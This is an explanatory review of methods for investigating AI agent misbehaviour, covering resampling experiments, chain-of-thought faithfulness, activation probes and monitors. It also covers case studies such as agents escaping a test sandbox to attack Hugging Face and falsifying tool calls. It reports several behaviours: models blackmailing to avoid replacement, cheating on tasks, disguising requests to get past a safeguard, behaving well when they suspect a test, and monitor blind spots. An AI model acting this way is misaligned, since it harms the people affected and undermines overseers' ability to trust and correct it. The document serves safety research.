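A commenter also raised an Anthropic experiment in which most of the models tested blackmailed an executive to avoid replacement, even when they had no assigned goal and no other conflict with the company. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a version of that scenario using a finer method called resampling, which keeps an episode up to a chosen sentence or step and lets the model continue from there many times. If the outcomes shift when the model has to write a different sentence in place of the original, the original sentence influenced them.

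In their scenario, an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that an executive will wipe it at 5 pm and that he is having an affair. The researchers took four reasoning models, collected 20 chains of thought from each that ended in blackmail, and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance. They measured a sentence's importance as

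importance(*S*) = *D*[*P*(outcome without *S*) ‖ *P*(outcome with *S*)]

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P* ln(*P*/*Q*), which is zero when the two distributions are the same.

Deleting a sentence once often doesn't remove its idea, because the model may write the same thought a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea no longer reappeared, and called the number of attempts its resilience. Their stricter importance measure uses only continuations in which the idea never appears.

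Sentences about self-preservation, such as a statement that the model's survival outweighs ethics, were the easiest to remove, disappearing after roughly one to four attempts. Their importance, measured as a divergence, was about 0.001 to 0.003. For an outcome with two equally likely possibilities, that would mean a shift of about two to four percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more on the stricter measure, but the simple measure gave all types of sentence about the same importance.

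The result is evidence that the models' statements about survival did not drive the blackmail. It is weaker evidence about whether survival was a motive, because a motive can influence a choice even if the model never states it. Macar and colleagues express the same reservation and describe their finding as null.

Macar and colleagues also found that testing a model's written reasoning by inserting handwritten sentences, as earlier researchers had done, can wrongly suggest that the reasoning has no influence. When they inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern, the rate of blackmail barely changed. When they instead sampled continuations from the model until one expressed the same kind of thought, the effects were much larger, and some replacements eliminated blackmail. The models often ignored or overwrote text that did not fit their reasoning.

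### Rerunning an agent from one action

Companies that offer models through an interface usually don't let outsiders restart the model halfway through its reasoning. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking*, a short project from January 2026, got around this by resampling whole actions, such as a tool call and its result. The agents played tic-tac-toe or chess against a program and could cheat by tampering with the game. They were also allowed to take a hint, but lost points for it.

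Before resampling anything, the researchers varied the price of the hint. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro bought fewer hints and cheated more as the price rose. Changing one quantity in steps is more informative than a single edit because it shows how much the agent will give up to avoid cheating. But each data point comes from only 20 episodes.

For an action *Aᵢ* and an outcome *m*, they then calculated

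effect(*Aᵢ*) = E[*m* | *A*₀, …, *Aᵢ*] − E[*m* | *A*₀, …, *Aᵢ*₋₁]

The first term is the average outcome when the action stays in the history, and the second is the average when the agent chooses that action again. In the episodes examined, o3's early attempt to read the opponent's source code made cheating more likely, even though the attempt had failed with an error message and o3 had learned nothing useful from it. GPT-5 did not show this effect.

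A transcript alone could have suggested the link between snooping and cheating, but the reruns give some reason to think it is causal. The evidence is moderate, as the researchers say. They resampled four episodes, 20 times before and after each action. In one episode, o3 went straight to its practice game, and the share of reruns in which it bought a hint instead of cheating rose from about 0.5 to about 0.8 over several actions. With samples that small, chance alone can produce a difference of nearly 0.3. The researchers make no claim about what o3 wanted. They mention the possibility that o3 had already written that it hoped to avoid hints and maximise its score, and that this thought led to both the snooping and the cheating.

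Long episodes complicate the method. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that redrawing one step also redraws every random step after it. A different ending may therefore come from chance in the later steps, which is why the formula above compares two averages rather than one rerun with the original. Steps can also substitute for each other. If the coding agent called the test outdated at step 60 and again at step 95, redrawing either remark alone might change nothing. For such cases, the same paper proposes Shapley values, which divide the credit among steps that interact.

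Researchers also have to choose between redrawing a step and removing it. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects removal because it puts the agent in a state it would not normally reach. The paper adds that a step with almost no direct effect on the final decision can still have a large total effect by changing what a later step does. Removal is easier to defend when the shortened history looks ordinary. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from a list of ten search results, keeps everything before that point identical and lets a search agent continue from an ordinary-looking list of nine. How useful a document looked in isolation did not predict how much it mattered to the rest of the search.

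### Attributing an action without a full rerun

Chen Qian and colleagues take a cheaper route in *The Why Behind the Action*. They keep the agent's final action fixed and show the model its recorded history one piece at a time. After each piece *Cᵢ* they calculate how probable the action has become:

*gᵢ* = log *p*(action | *C*₁, …, *Cᵢ*) − log *p*(action | *C*₁, …, *Cᵢ*₋₁)

A large *gᵢ* means that a piece of the history made the action much more likely. The method then scores each sentence in that piece by how far the action's probability falls when the sentence is removed, and by how well the sentence supports the action when the rest of the history is removed.

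In one example, a customer asks about a late delivery and the agent issues a refund nobody requested. Nothing crashes, and the customer may be pleased, so a search for errors would miss it. The method traces the refund to a stored memory recording that earlier refunds had received high scores. This is useful to whoever runs the service, because they can delete or correct the memory.

The evidence is still limited, because Qian and colleagues used only nine trajectories from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and designed eight of them to show particular kinds of influence. The score also depends on what came earlier in the history. If the agent writes "I will issue a refund" just before it does so, that sentence will sharply raise the probability of the refund, though the memory may have caused the decision. To check, someone would need to remove the memory and rerun the episode. The method also requires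 the model's probabilities for a given text, which a company may not disclose.

### Scoring an explanation by its predictions

Researchers chose the edits in all these studies. CHIVE, a pipeline that Karvonen and colleagues built at Anthropic, automates that choice. An AI investigator picks out odd behaviour from 30 responses to each prompt, then runs 5 to 15 prompt-editing experiments on it. A separate AI judge decides how well the results support the proposed explanation.

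In one case, the model Gemma made an error in code for random numbers, which the investigator attributed to misleading parameter names. If that is right, other names would prevent the error, and the pipeline can test this by renaming the parameters and counting how often the error still occurs.

Karvonen and colleagues expect many explanations that pass this process to be partly wrong or to leave out something important, so they do not use them as the answer key. They have other AI agents read the transcript and estimate the probability that a particular edit will change the behaviour, then check those estimates against the measured result. With 30 responses per version, only fairly large changes can be distinguished from chance.

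Some of these agents could also make five calls to one of three tools that read activations: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle (a model that answers questions about activations) or a natural-language autoencoder (which describes activations in words). Agents with any of these tools did no better than agents with only the transcript, across two target models and three families of predictor. The tools' output usually included both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. The transcript usually showed both as well.

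This is evidence against the idea that activation-reading tools routinely add something to a careful reading of the transcript. As with the SAE probes, it is weaker evidence about traced mechanisms. Most of the behaviours were also fairly simple, such as coding mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic uses these tools on more sophisticated conduct, often to judge what a model believed, which a simple rerun can't settle. They still advise treating causal claims from such tools as only suggestive.

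### Chains of thought that leave out the cause

The main objection to behavioural study is that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its actions. Macar and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a hint to multiple-choice questions that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They picked 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they chose a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the hint's influence.

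They then copied the first sentences of each chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The model reached the hinted answer more often as they copied more sentences, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider, so a reader looking for a single false sentence might not find one.

The problem seems to be growing, at least at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

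OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that most of the decline comes from shorter reasoning, which is sometimes empty or nearly so. Much of the gap closes when Astra writes at greater length. The gap remained in two sets of tests, where a change the testers had made to the task shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of the change.

OpenAI also asked models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 managed this in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. A model that can control its reasoning this way on request could in principle also leave inconvenient information out of it, though the test does not show that it does so unasked.

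Astra also needs to write out less of its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without any written reasoning, Astra can solve maths problems that take humans 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. For tasks that do require reasoning, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide it in unrelated text. Astra has a looped design, which passes text through the same layers repeatedly. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worry that other companies will copy and extend this design until nobody can read a model's reasoning steps. OpenAI is fairly confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

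### What reruns can do without honest reasoning

Defenders of behavioural study can reply that a rerun measures what the agent does, so it works even if the agent's stated reasoning is dishonest. The hint experiment supports this, because running the questions with and without the hint revealed the hint's influence even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. Similarly, OpenAI's testers knew that Astra's justifications were incomplete because they had compared its answers with and without the change.

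The UK institute varied Astra's instructions in simulated cybersecurity challenges. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. The institute could measure this drop regardless of what Astra wrote. Reading its writing alone would have been a poor guide, because in a subset of runs prone to such attacks, Astra always considered the limits of its assignment but often went beyond them anyway.

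The drop may not carry over to real systems. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected its actions. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had the same problem. In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of 20,000 when the prompt explained the harm bad data would do. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in 41.1% to 50.6% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Apollo does not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

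As with the logging in agent B's case, someone also has to suspect the right cause. Macar and colleagues had planted the hint themselves, so they knew what to remove. An investigator with one strange episode has hundreds of candidate causes, and the agent's reasoning doesn't help narrow them down if it never mentions the cause. Less readable chains of thought therefore weaken behavioural experiments too, because they make good hypotheses harder to find.

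Editing text cannot remove every influence on an agent's behaviour, because a habit learned in training is present in every rerun, with or without the remark at step 60. An investigator can still give the agent a different task that would reveal the habit. However, an agent that recognises staged tests, as agent B might, could hide the habit there too.

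## Investigations of real incidents and audits before release

People who investigate a real incident have to work with the records it left, whereas the researchers in the experiments described so far built the situation themselves and could run it again. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks, escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main model behind the incident was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

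OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. An independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was published the same day. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked on it at OpenAI's offices for six days. Their main sources were text from an improvised message board, on which the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, with complete chains of thought.

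OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them used the board and about 700 joined the attack. No human could have read all the material in six days. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents, and then read selected passages themselves. To check that the transcripts were reasonably complete, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the source of each. They traced 93 to the exact actions that produced them, and six more to the agents that probably wrote them.

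All of this evidence was text. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, so the investigators could not question it or rerun an episode from a chosen step. They could not have trained a probe on it either, because stored transcripts do not contain activations, and getting them requires running the model.

### What the agents were after

In July, Fortune (2026) reported the first public explanation, that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. It also reported that OpenAI saw no malicious intent. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and reached a somewhat different conclusion, that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way. They had already found a way to produce the answers,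 but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

The investigators also had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Stated reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
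|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software that the task was about | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30. In its technical report, OpenAI nevertheless describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The same transcripts can support both accounts, since most agents gave both reasons. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the classifications in detail, so this split is weak evidence about which motive mattered more. A rerun could have tested this, for example by telling the agents how the scorer worked and counting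 how many still joined.

Helping other agents comes last in the table, but it may have mattered more than its position suggests. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes this training carried over to improvised channels. A habit of cooperating could lead an agent to join a group project even if the agent didn't give it as a reason.

On some other questions, the agents' reasoning was unusually frank. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A few held back for ethical reasons, including one that refused to take part. The search found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none did.

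Concealment was harder to assess. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and at least 96 transcripts contained tool calls that an agent had falsified. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the scorer rather than a person. The falsifications they found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out ones that were harder to detect. The record of actions was therefore partly false, a problem beyond the usual worry that the written reasoning in a transcript leaves something out.

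Wijk and colleagues call their answers preliminary and say they are less confident than they would be about a simpler incident. The AI agents that did the analysis wrote more than a thousand pages, and the investigators noticed some of the errors only much later. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it lied to them.

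### Where the behaviour came from

The agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR considers these questions of explanation and transfer important. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants such investigations to examine whether misbehaviour goes back to particular training runs and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

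OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought, actions and final outputs from millions of episodes in past training and evaluation runs. Cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and agents mostly cheated by finding answers on public websites or in version histories. In one of those runs, agents also probed infrastructure outside their task more and more often. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it exactly and received a reward.

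Rewarded examples like this make the training explanation plausible, but the rising rates are only correlational evidence, since many other things change during a training run. The direct test would be to train the model again without those rewards and see whether it still cheats. A circuit analysis could not replace that test, because it describes what the finished model computes, not which training episodes made it that way.

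The evidence about impossible tasks is stronger. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Presumably the tasks were assigned without regard to differences between the agents, which makes this close to an experiment. Agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were also more likely to join the board.

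OpenAI then built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's released products. This result is useful for deciding how to run such a model, but it doesn't show whether the instructions or the software made the difference, since both changed at once.

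OpenAI's response also relies partly on text. It plans to strengthen isolation and extend automated monitoring of chains of thought, aiming to cover every workload in which a model has tools. OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitor's usefulness depends on its false-positive rate, because under the new rules staff who receive one of the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring also depends on models continuing to write down what they are doing.

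### A model that behaved well and suspected a test

The Hugging Face agents wrote so openly that investigators could learn a great deal by reading what they wrote. Auditors have a different problem when a model may be behaving well because it has noticed the test. Anthropic faced this problem in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, its most aligned model yet by the company's own measures. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that evaluation awareness explained part of the model's low deception rates.

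Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *a* of the test episodes. It misbehaves at rate *r*₁ when it suspects a test and at rate *r*₂ when it does not. The auditors then measure

measured rate = *a* · *r*₁ + (1 − *a*) · *r*₂

Auditors want to measure something closer to *r*₂, the rate of misbehaviour when the model doesn't suspect a test, because in real use there is usually no test to notice. If the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test (*r*₁ = 0) and it suspects one in 30% of episodes, they will measure 70% of *r*₂, which is a tolerable error. If it suspects one in 99% of episodes, they will measure an *r*₂ of 5% as 0.05%, or one episode in 2,000. The most alarming scenarios, such as an opportunity for blackmail, are also the easiest for a model to recognise as staged.

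Behavioural testing alone can't fix this, because auditors do not observe *a*. They can count how often the model writes that it is being tested, but it may suspect a test without saying so. They can make the scenario more realistic, but then they have to guess whether the model believed it. Anthropic had this problem with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. According to the model's card, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic withheld the full results for three families of scenarios, in which a model might commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a financial crime. Haiku had often written that it was being tested, and Anthropic expected that it also knew in cases where it had not said so.

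Anthropic could study Sonnet 4.5 in more depth because it had access to the model's internals. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety document published with the model, compares the model's internal representations over the course of training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger, and that they were active when the model read a series of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail.

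Anthropic's researchers then used steering to suppress these representations during the tests. They looked separately at honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, and at longer, multi-turn audits. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned much less often that it might be in a test. In some cases it also misbehaved more, so part of its good behaviour in those tests had depended on something the researchers suppressed.

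The researchers kept the text of the scenario the same, which a behavioural experiment could not have done, because any edit that makes a scenario look more real also changes the situation the model is responding to. They did not need a circuit, because they were asking only whether the suspicion affected the model's conduct, not how the model had formed it or which later components acted on it. Tracing the circuit might help someone remove the suspicion more cleanly, but it would not change the warning about the test scores.

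The researchers may have suppressed more than a suspicion of being tested. A representation of "fake or suspicious content" may also make a model wary of fraud and manipulation in ordinary use, and one of "rationalism and AI safety" may encode part of what the model has learned about how an AI should behave. Suppressing these representations could have made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more by making it less careful, whatever it believed about the test. Steering can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to the concept. A common check is to subtract unrelated directions of the same size and see whether misbehaviour also rises. This check doesn't separate suspicion of a test from general caution if the same direction represents both.

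For the same reason, the rate under steering is not an estimate of *r*₂. It comes from a steered model, which nobody deploys. If steering had not changed the rate, that would also have been hard to interpret, since the model might represent the test somewhere the steering did not affect.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, argues that awareness of being tested was probably not the main reason for the model's better scores, though he accepts that it had some effect in many places. He notes that the model also improved on tests with so little context that the identical situation could have arisen in real use. This is a good behavioural argument, because a model cannot react to a difference that isn't there. It applies best to short, ordinary requests and offers little evidence about elaborate agentic scenarios, where the steering result is more informative.

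### Internal evidence about agents' episodes in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was applying similar tools to its agents' behaviour in actual work. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes incidents with earlier versions of that model. In one, a safeguard in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, stopped the model from starting a process with extra permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get round it by disguising the request. A second safeguard stopped that attempt too.

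Sparse autoencoder features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active alongside the reasoning in these episodes. Anthropic concluded that the model had been aware that its actions were deceptive, even where its reasoning and output left this unclear. According to hugobowne's *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial guide to the card, Anthropic trained the autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to find the features that mattered causally. A gradient estimates how much a small change in a feature would change the output, and using gradients takes less computation than changing each feature and rerunning the model.

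As with the deleted test, the remedy depends on whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or knowingly broke them. The features are some evidence that it knew, but they do not fully support Anthropic's conclusion on their own. A concealment feature might respond to the topic of concealment as well as to an intention to conceal. Anthropic's card for another Claude model reports a similar problem in a section on the model's "internal conflation of roleplay with deception", so a feature that seems to indicate lying may be active when a model is only playing a part.

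Anthropic also examined, on a large scale, activations from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. It separately analysed overly aggressive actions, looking for the representations that mediate destructive behaviour. This is closer to mechanistic study than listing the active features, because a representation that mediates an action has to influence it. Anthropic says that a later model, Mythos 5, still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. In the Hugging Face incident, investigators reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI's agents from the agents' writing alone. Internal evidence is more useful when the model has not written down that awareness.

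The 2026 cards also report on evaluation awareness. The wiki page *Claude Mythos Preview* quotes the finding that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. By the formula above, this could hide at most 29% of the misbehaviour if the suspicion were spread evenly over the scenarios, but much more if it were concentrated in those most likely to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. An auditor therefore has to measure both whether a model recognises tests and how much that changes its behaviour.

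Decisions that changed because of these analyses are hard to find. Before Anthropic let Mythos Preview work as an agent on its internal tools, it held the model back for 24 hours while a team that included interpretability researchers ran about a dozen quick assessments, according to the same wiki page. Evidence from the model's internals could have influenced that decision. Anthropic later restricted outside access to the model, but hugobowne's *Overview* attributes this to its cybersecurity capabilities. In the clearest case of a changed decision, Anthropic withheld test results for Haiku 4.5 because of what the model had written.

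### Missing comparisons and selected evidence

These cases show that each kind of method can produce useful findings, but not which works better. Testing that would require giving the same episodes to two teams, one with only transcripts and one that also had activations, and comparing their conclusions. Anthropic's analysts already knew that the Mythos episodes involved a disguised request when they looked at the features, and a careful reader might have concluded from the transcript alone that the model knew what it was doing. Conversely, nobody knows what the research model's activations would have added to the Hugging Face investigation. Neither case has an independent record of what the agents knew or wanted, whereas the organisers of a controlled audit know the answer because they planted it.

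Developers also choose which cases and which data other people see. The Hugging Face investigation gives a partial measure of that choice's effect. For their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a fuller set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators learned that agents had falsified tool calls only after they received this set. If they had stopped after the second visit, they would have based their report on transcripts without knowing that some were partly false.

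OpenAI also set the period under investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say it formally began on 26 June, but almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the agents' use of improvised message boards in training, which had been going on since May, and their compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from chains of thought, so the investigators had to paraphrase others.

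Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI was forthcoming and that their report notes any removals important to their conclusions. They also say they were aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced some wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one commenter blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for investigators to have the same kind of access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board, by law if necessary.

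Access to internals is even scarcer. Anthropic's staff carried out the feature analyses of Mythos Preview, and outsiders cannot inspect the model's activations. Other researchers can dispute what Anthropic infers from a concealment feature, but they cannot run the same episode and check whether the feature was active.

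## What probes detect in agent episodes

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with enough computing power can run these open-weight models and record what they compute. In 2026 several groups used open-weight models to test whether probes can tell when an agent is doing something it should not. As in the example of the deleted test, researchers label single steps or whole episodes, record activations and fit a classifier to them. They often read the activations at the last token, because by then the model has processed everything before it. On a new episode, the probe gives each step a score, and researchers need a rule to turn the scores *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ into a verdict on the whole episode.

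The simplest rule takes the highest score, *S* = max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ), and flags the episode if *S* passes a threshold. This suits a case like the deleted test, where one bad step in 200 should flag the episode, but it also means that a single false alarm flags a harmless one. Researchers can instead score the whole transcript once at the end, or train a small network on the sequence of activations across steps.

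A probe can use activations from a model other than the agent. A researcher without access to the agent's weights can give the transcript to a second model and record that model's activations as it reads. Because the second model receives only the transcript, a probe on it classifies text. A probe on the agent's own activations might also detect something the transcript leaves out, such as a goal the agent acquired in training.

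### Probes for knowing falsehoods

The strongest results for probes come from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trains probes to detect knowing falsehoods rather than an agent's intentions. A knowing falsehood is a statement that the model believes to be false. To train the probes, the team built FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a dataset of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, half with a knowing falsehood and half without.

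About three quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets. The team added a question to each, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and an honest or dishonest reply. In another 18%, models played games of deception or responded to instructions or pressure to lie, among other things. The rest cover special cases, such as an assistant that misreports an earlier tool result. The transcript or common knowledge always shows that any dishonest statement is false, so the label holds whichever model processes the text. Most of the situations are artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts contain written reasoning.

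A search for false statements would miss the coding agent's final report, which was literally true. Hollinsworth and colleagues get round this problem by adding a question. After each tool call, they append something like "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" to a copy of the transcript and fill in the answer "No." themselves. If the agent has deleted a test without permission, that answer is false, and the activations may reflect this. They repeat the procedure with the answer "Yes." and subtract:

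score at step *t* = *s*(transcript up to *t*, question, "No.") − *s*(transcript up to *t*, question, "Yes.")

The subtraction removes anything that raises both scores equally, such as the transcript's topic. All four types of probe in the study read six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. The probes differ in how many tokens they read and how they combine them, as the table shows for Qwen3.5-397B, one of the study's largest agents.

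| Probe | How it works | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | A weighted sum at one token in each layer, averaged over layers | 24,582 |
| MLPEnsemble | A small neural network at the same token in each layer, averaged over layers | 6.3 million |
| EFC | Averages over all tokens of the question and answer, and measures of how the activations vary together | 3.2 million |
| Axial | A small transformer that combines information across those tokens and across layers | 7.3 million |

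### Results on agents with a hidden task

The team tested the probes on two sets of agent tasks, SHADE-Arena (700 episodes per agent) and BashArena (3,140 per agent). In every episode the agent had an ordinary task, and in some it also had instructions to carry out a side task the user had not asked for. An AI judge marked the first step that served the side task. That step and all later ones counted as positive, and all other steps as negative. The probe therefore had to detect whether the agent had already started on the side task, even if the current step was harmless.

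For comparison, several language-model monitors read the user's request and the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results, and gave each step a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, while the best monitors reached 0.977 and 0.976.

These small differences in AUROC hide a larger one at low false-positive rates. AUROC takes every threshold into account, but an operator who can tolerate alarms on only 1% of harmless steps needs a detector that scores positive steps above nearly all harmless ones. The next table gives the share of positive steps that three detectors caught on BashArena at that false-positive rate. In the last column, the detector is the agent's own model, reading the transcript as a monitor.

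| Agent | EFC probe | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Agent's own model as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 35% | 42% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66% | 51% | No usable threshold |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 48% | 76% |

On SHADE-Arena, the EFC probe again caught 73% of the positive steps for Qwen3.5-397B, while the agent's own model, used as a monitor, caught 30%. Hollinsworth and colleagues add that probes cost a fraction as much to run as the monitors.

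Part of the gap comes from the way monitors give scores. Nemotron gave the maximum score of 100 to 1.03% of the harmless steps, so no threshold could keep its false alarms down to 1%, however well it ranked the other steps. When the false-alarm limit was raised to 5% on SHADE-Arena, monitors overtook the probes for two of the three largest agents. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, Claude Haiku 5.5 caught about 89% of the positive steps and the best probe 79%. On Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol caught 92% and the best probe 89%. The team counted a monitor's refusal to answer as an alarm, which may have helped Haiku and Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to score about half of the positive steps from Qwen3.5-397B, so its results are a poor measure of how well it can read a transcript.

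The monitors also had no access to the agent's reasoning or to the system prompt that assigned the side task. If that prompt was still in the context when the team recorded activations, the probes may have detected the instruction itself. The agent's own answer to the added question is a fairer comparison, because it comes from the same context. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured it by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and "No". At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe for each of the three largest agents still caught more positive steps than this measure did.

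A more serious limitation is that the agents were instructed to misbehave. An agent secretly pursuing a second task presumably represents that task clearly. But an agent that gradually comes to treat a valid test as outdated may not represent its conduct as going against the user's wishes, in which case a probe for knowing falsehoods would detect nothing.

A simple linear probe sometimes did worse than more complex ones. On Kimi K3, LinearEnsemble reached an AUROC of 0.89 on SHADE-Arena, while the EFC and axial probes reached 0.98. But on Nemotron-3 Ultra, LinearEnsemble caught 46% of the positive steps at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with about 30% for each of the two more complex probes. All types did much worse on small models, and on Qwen3.5-2B the best probe caught only 14% of the positive steps. Adding training data was still improving the results when the team ran out of it.

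Probe performance also depended on the question. For BashArena, the team asked whether the agent had taken "actions towards a hidden side task", because more general questions caused false positives in long episodes. The more specific question raised one probe's AUROC on Kimi K3 by up to 0.12. An operator who does not know what kind of misbehaviour to expect might have to use a general question.

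### Can activations add anything to the text?

One objection is that a probe cannot know more than a sufficiently good reader of the text. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, states it as a proposition. Let *O* be everything that an observer can see, *A* the activations, and *Y* the fact that the monitor should establish, such as whether the agent will misbehave. Then

*I*(*Y*; *A* | *O*) = 0

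where *I* is the mutual information, the amount that *A* would add to what *O* already reveals about *Y*. The proof is short. A model with fixed weights *θ* computes its activations from its input, so *A* = *f*(*O*, *θ*), and anyone who knows *O* could in principle work out *A*. Any rule for classifying activations is therefore also a rule for classifying text, though perhaps a very complicated one. The best possible text classifier must do at least as well as the best possible probe.

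The proposition does not cover real monitors, which may fail to use information that is in the text. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, found such a failure in guard models, language models trained to label content as safe or unsafe. They used pairs of transcripts with the same messages and final action. The transcripts differed only in the description of the tool the agent called. One version left out some information, which made the call unsafe. The guards' verdicts ranked that version as less safe no more often than chance, while a single direction in their activations did so in up to 94% of pairs. The guards had processed the relevant information, but it did not affect their verdicts.

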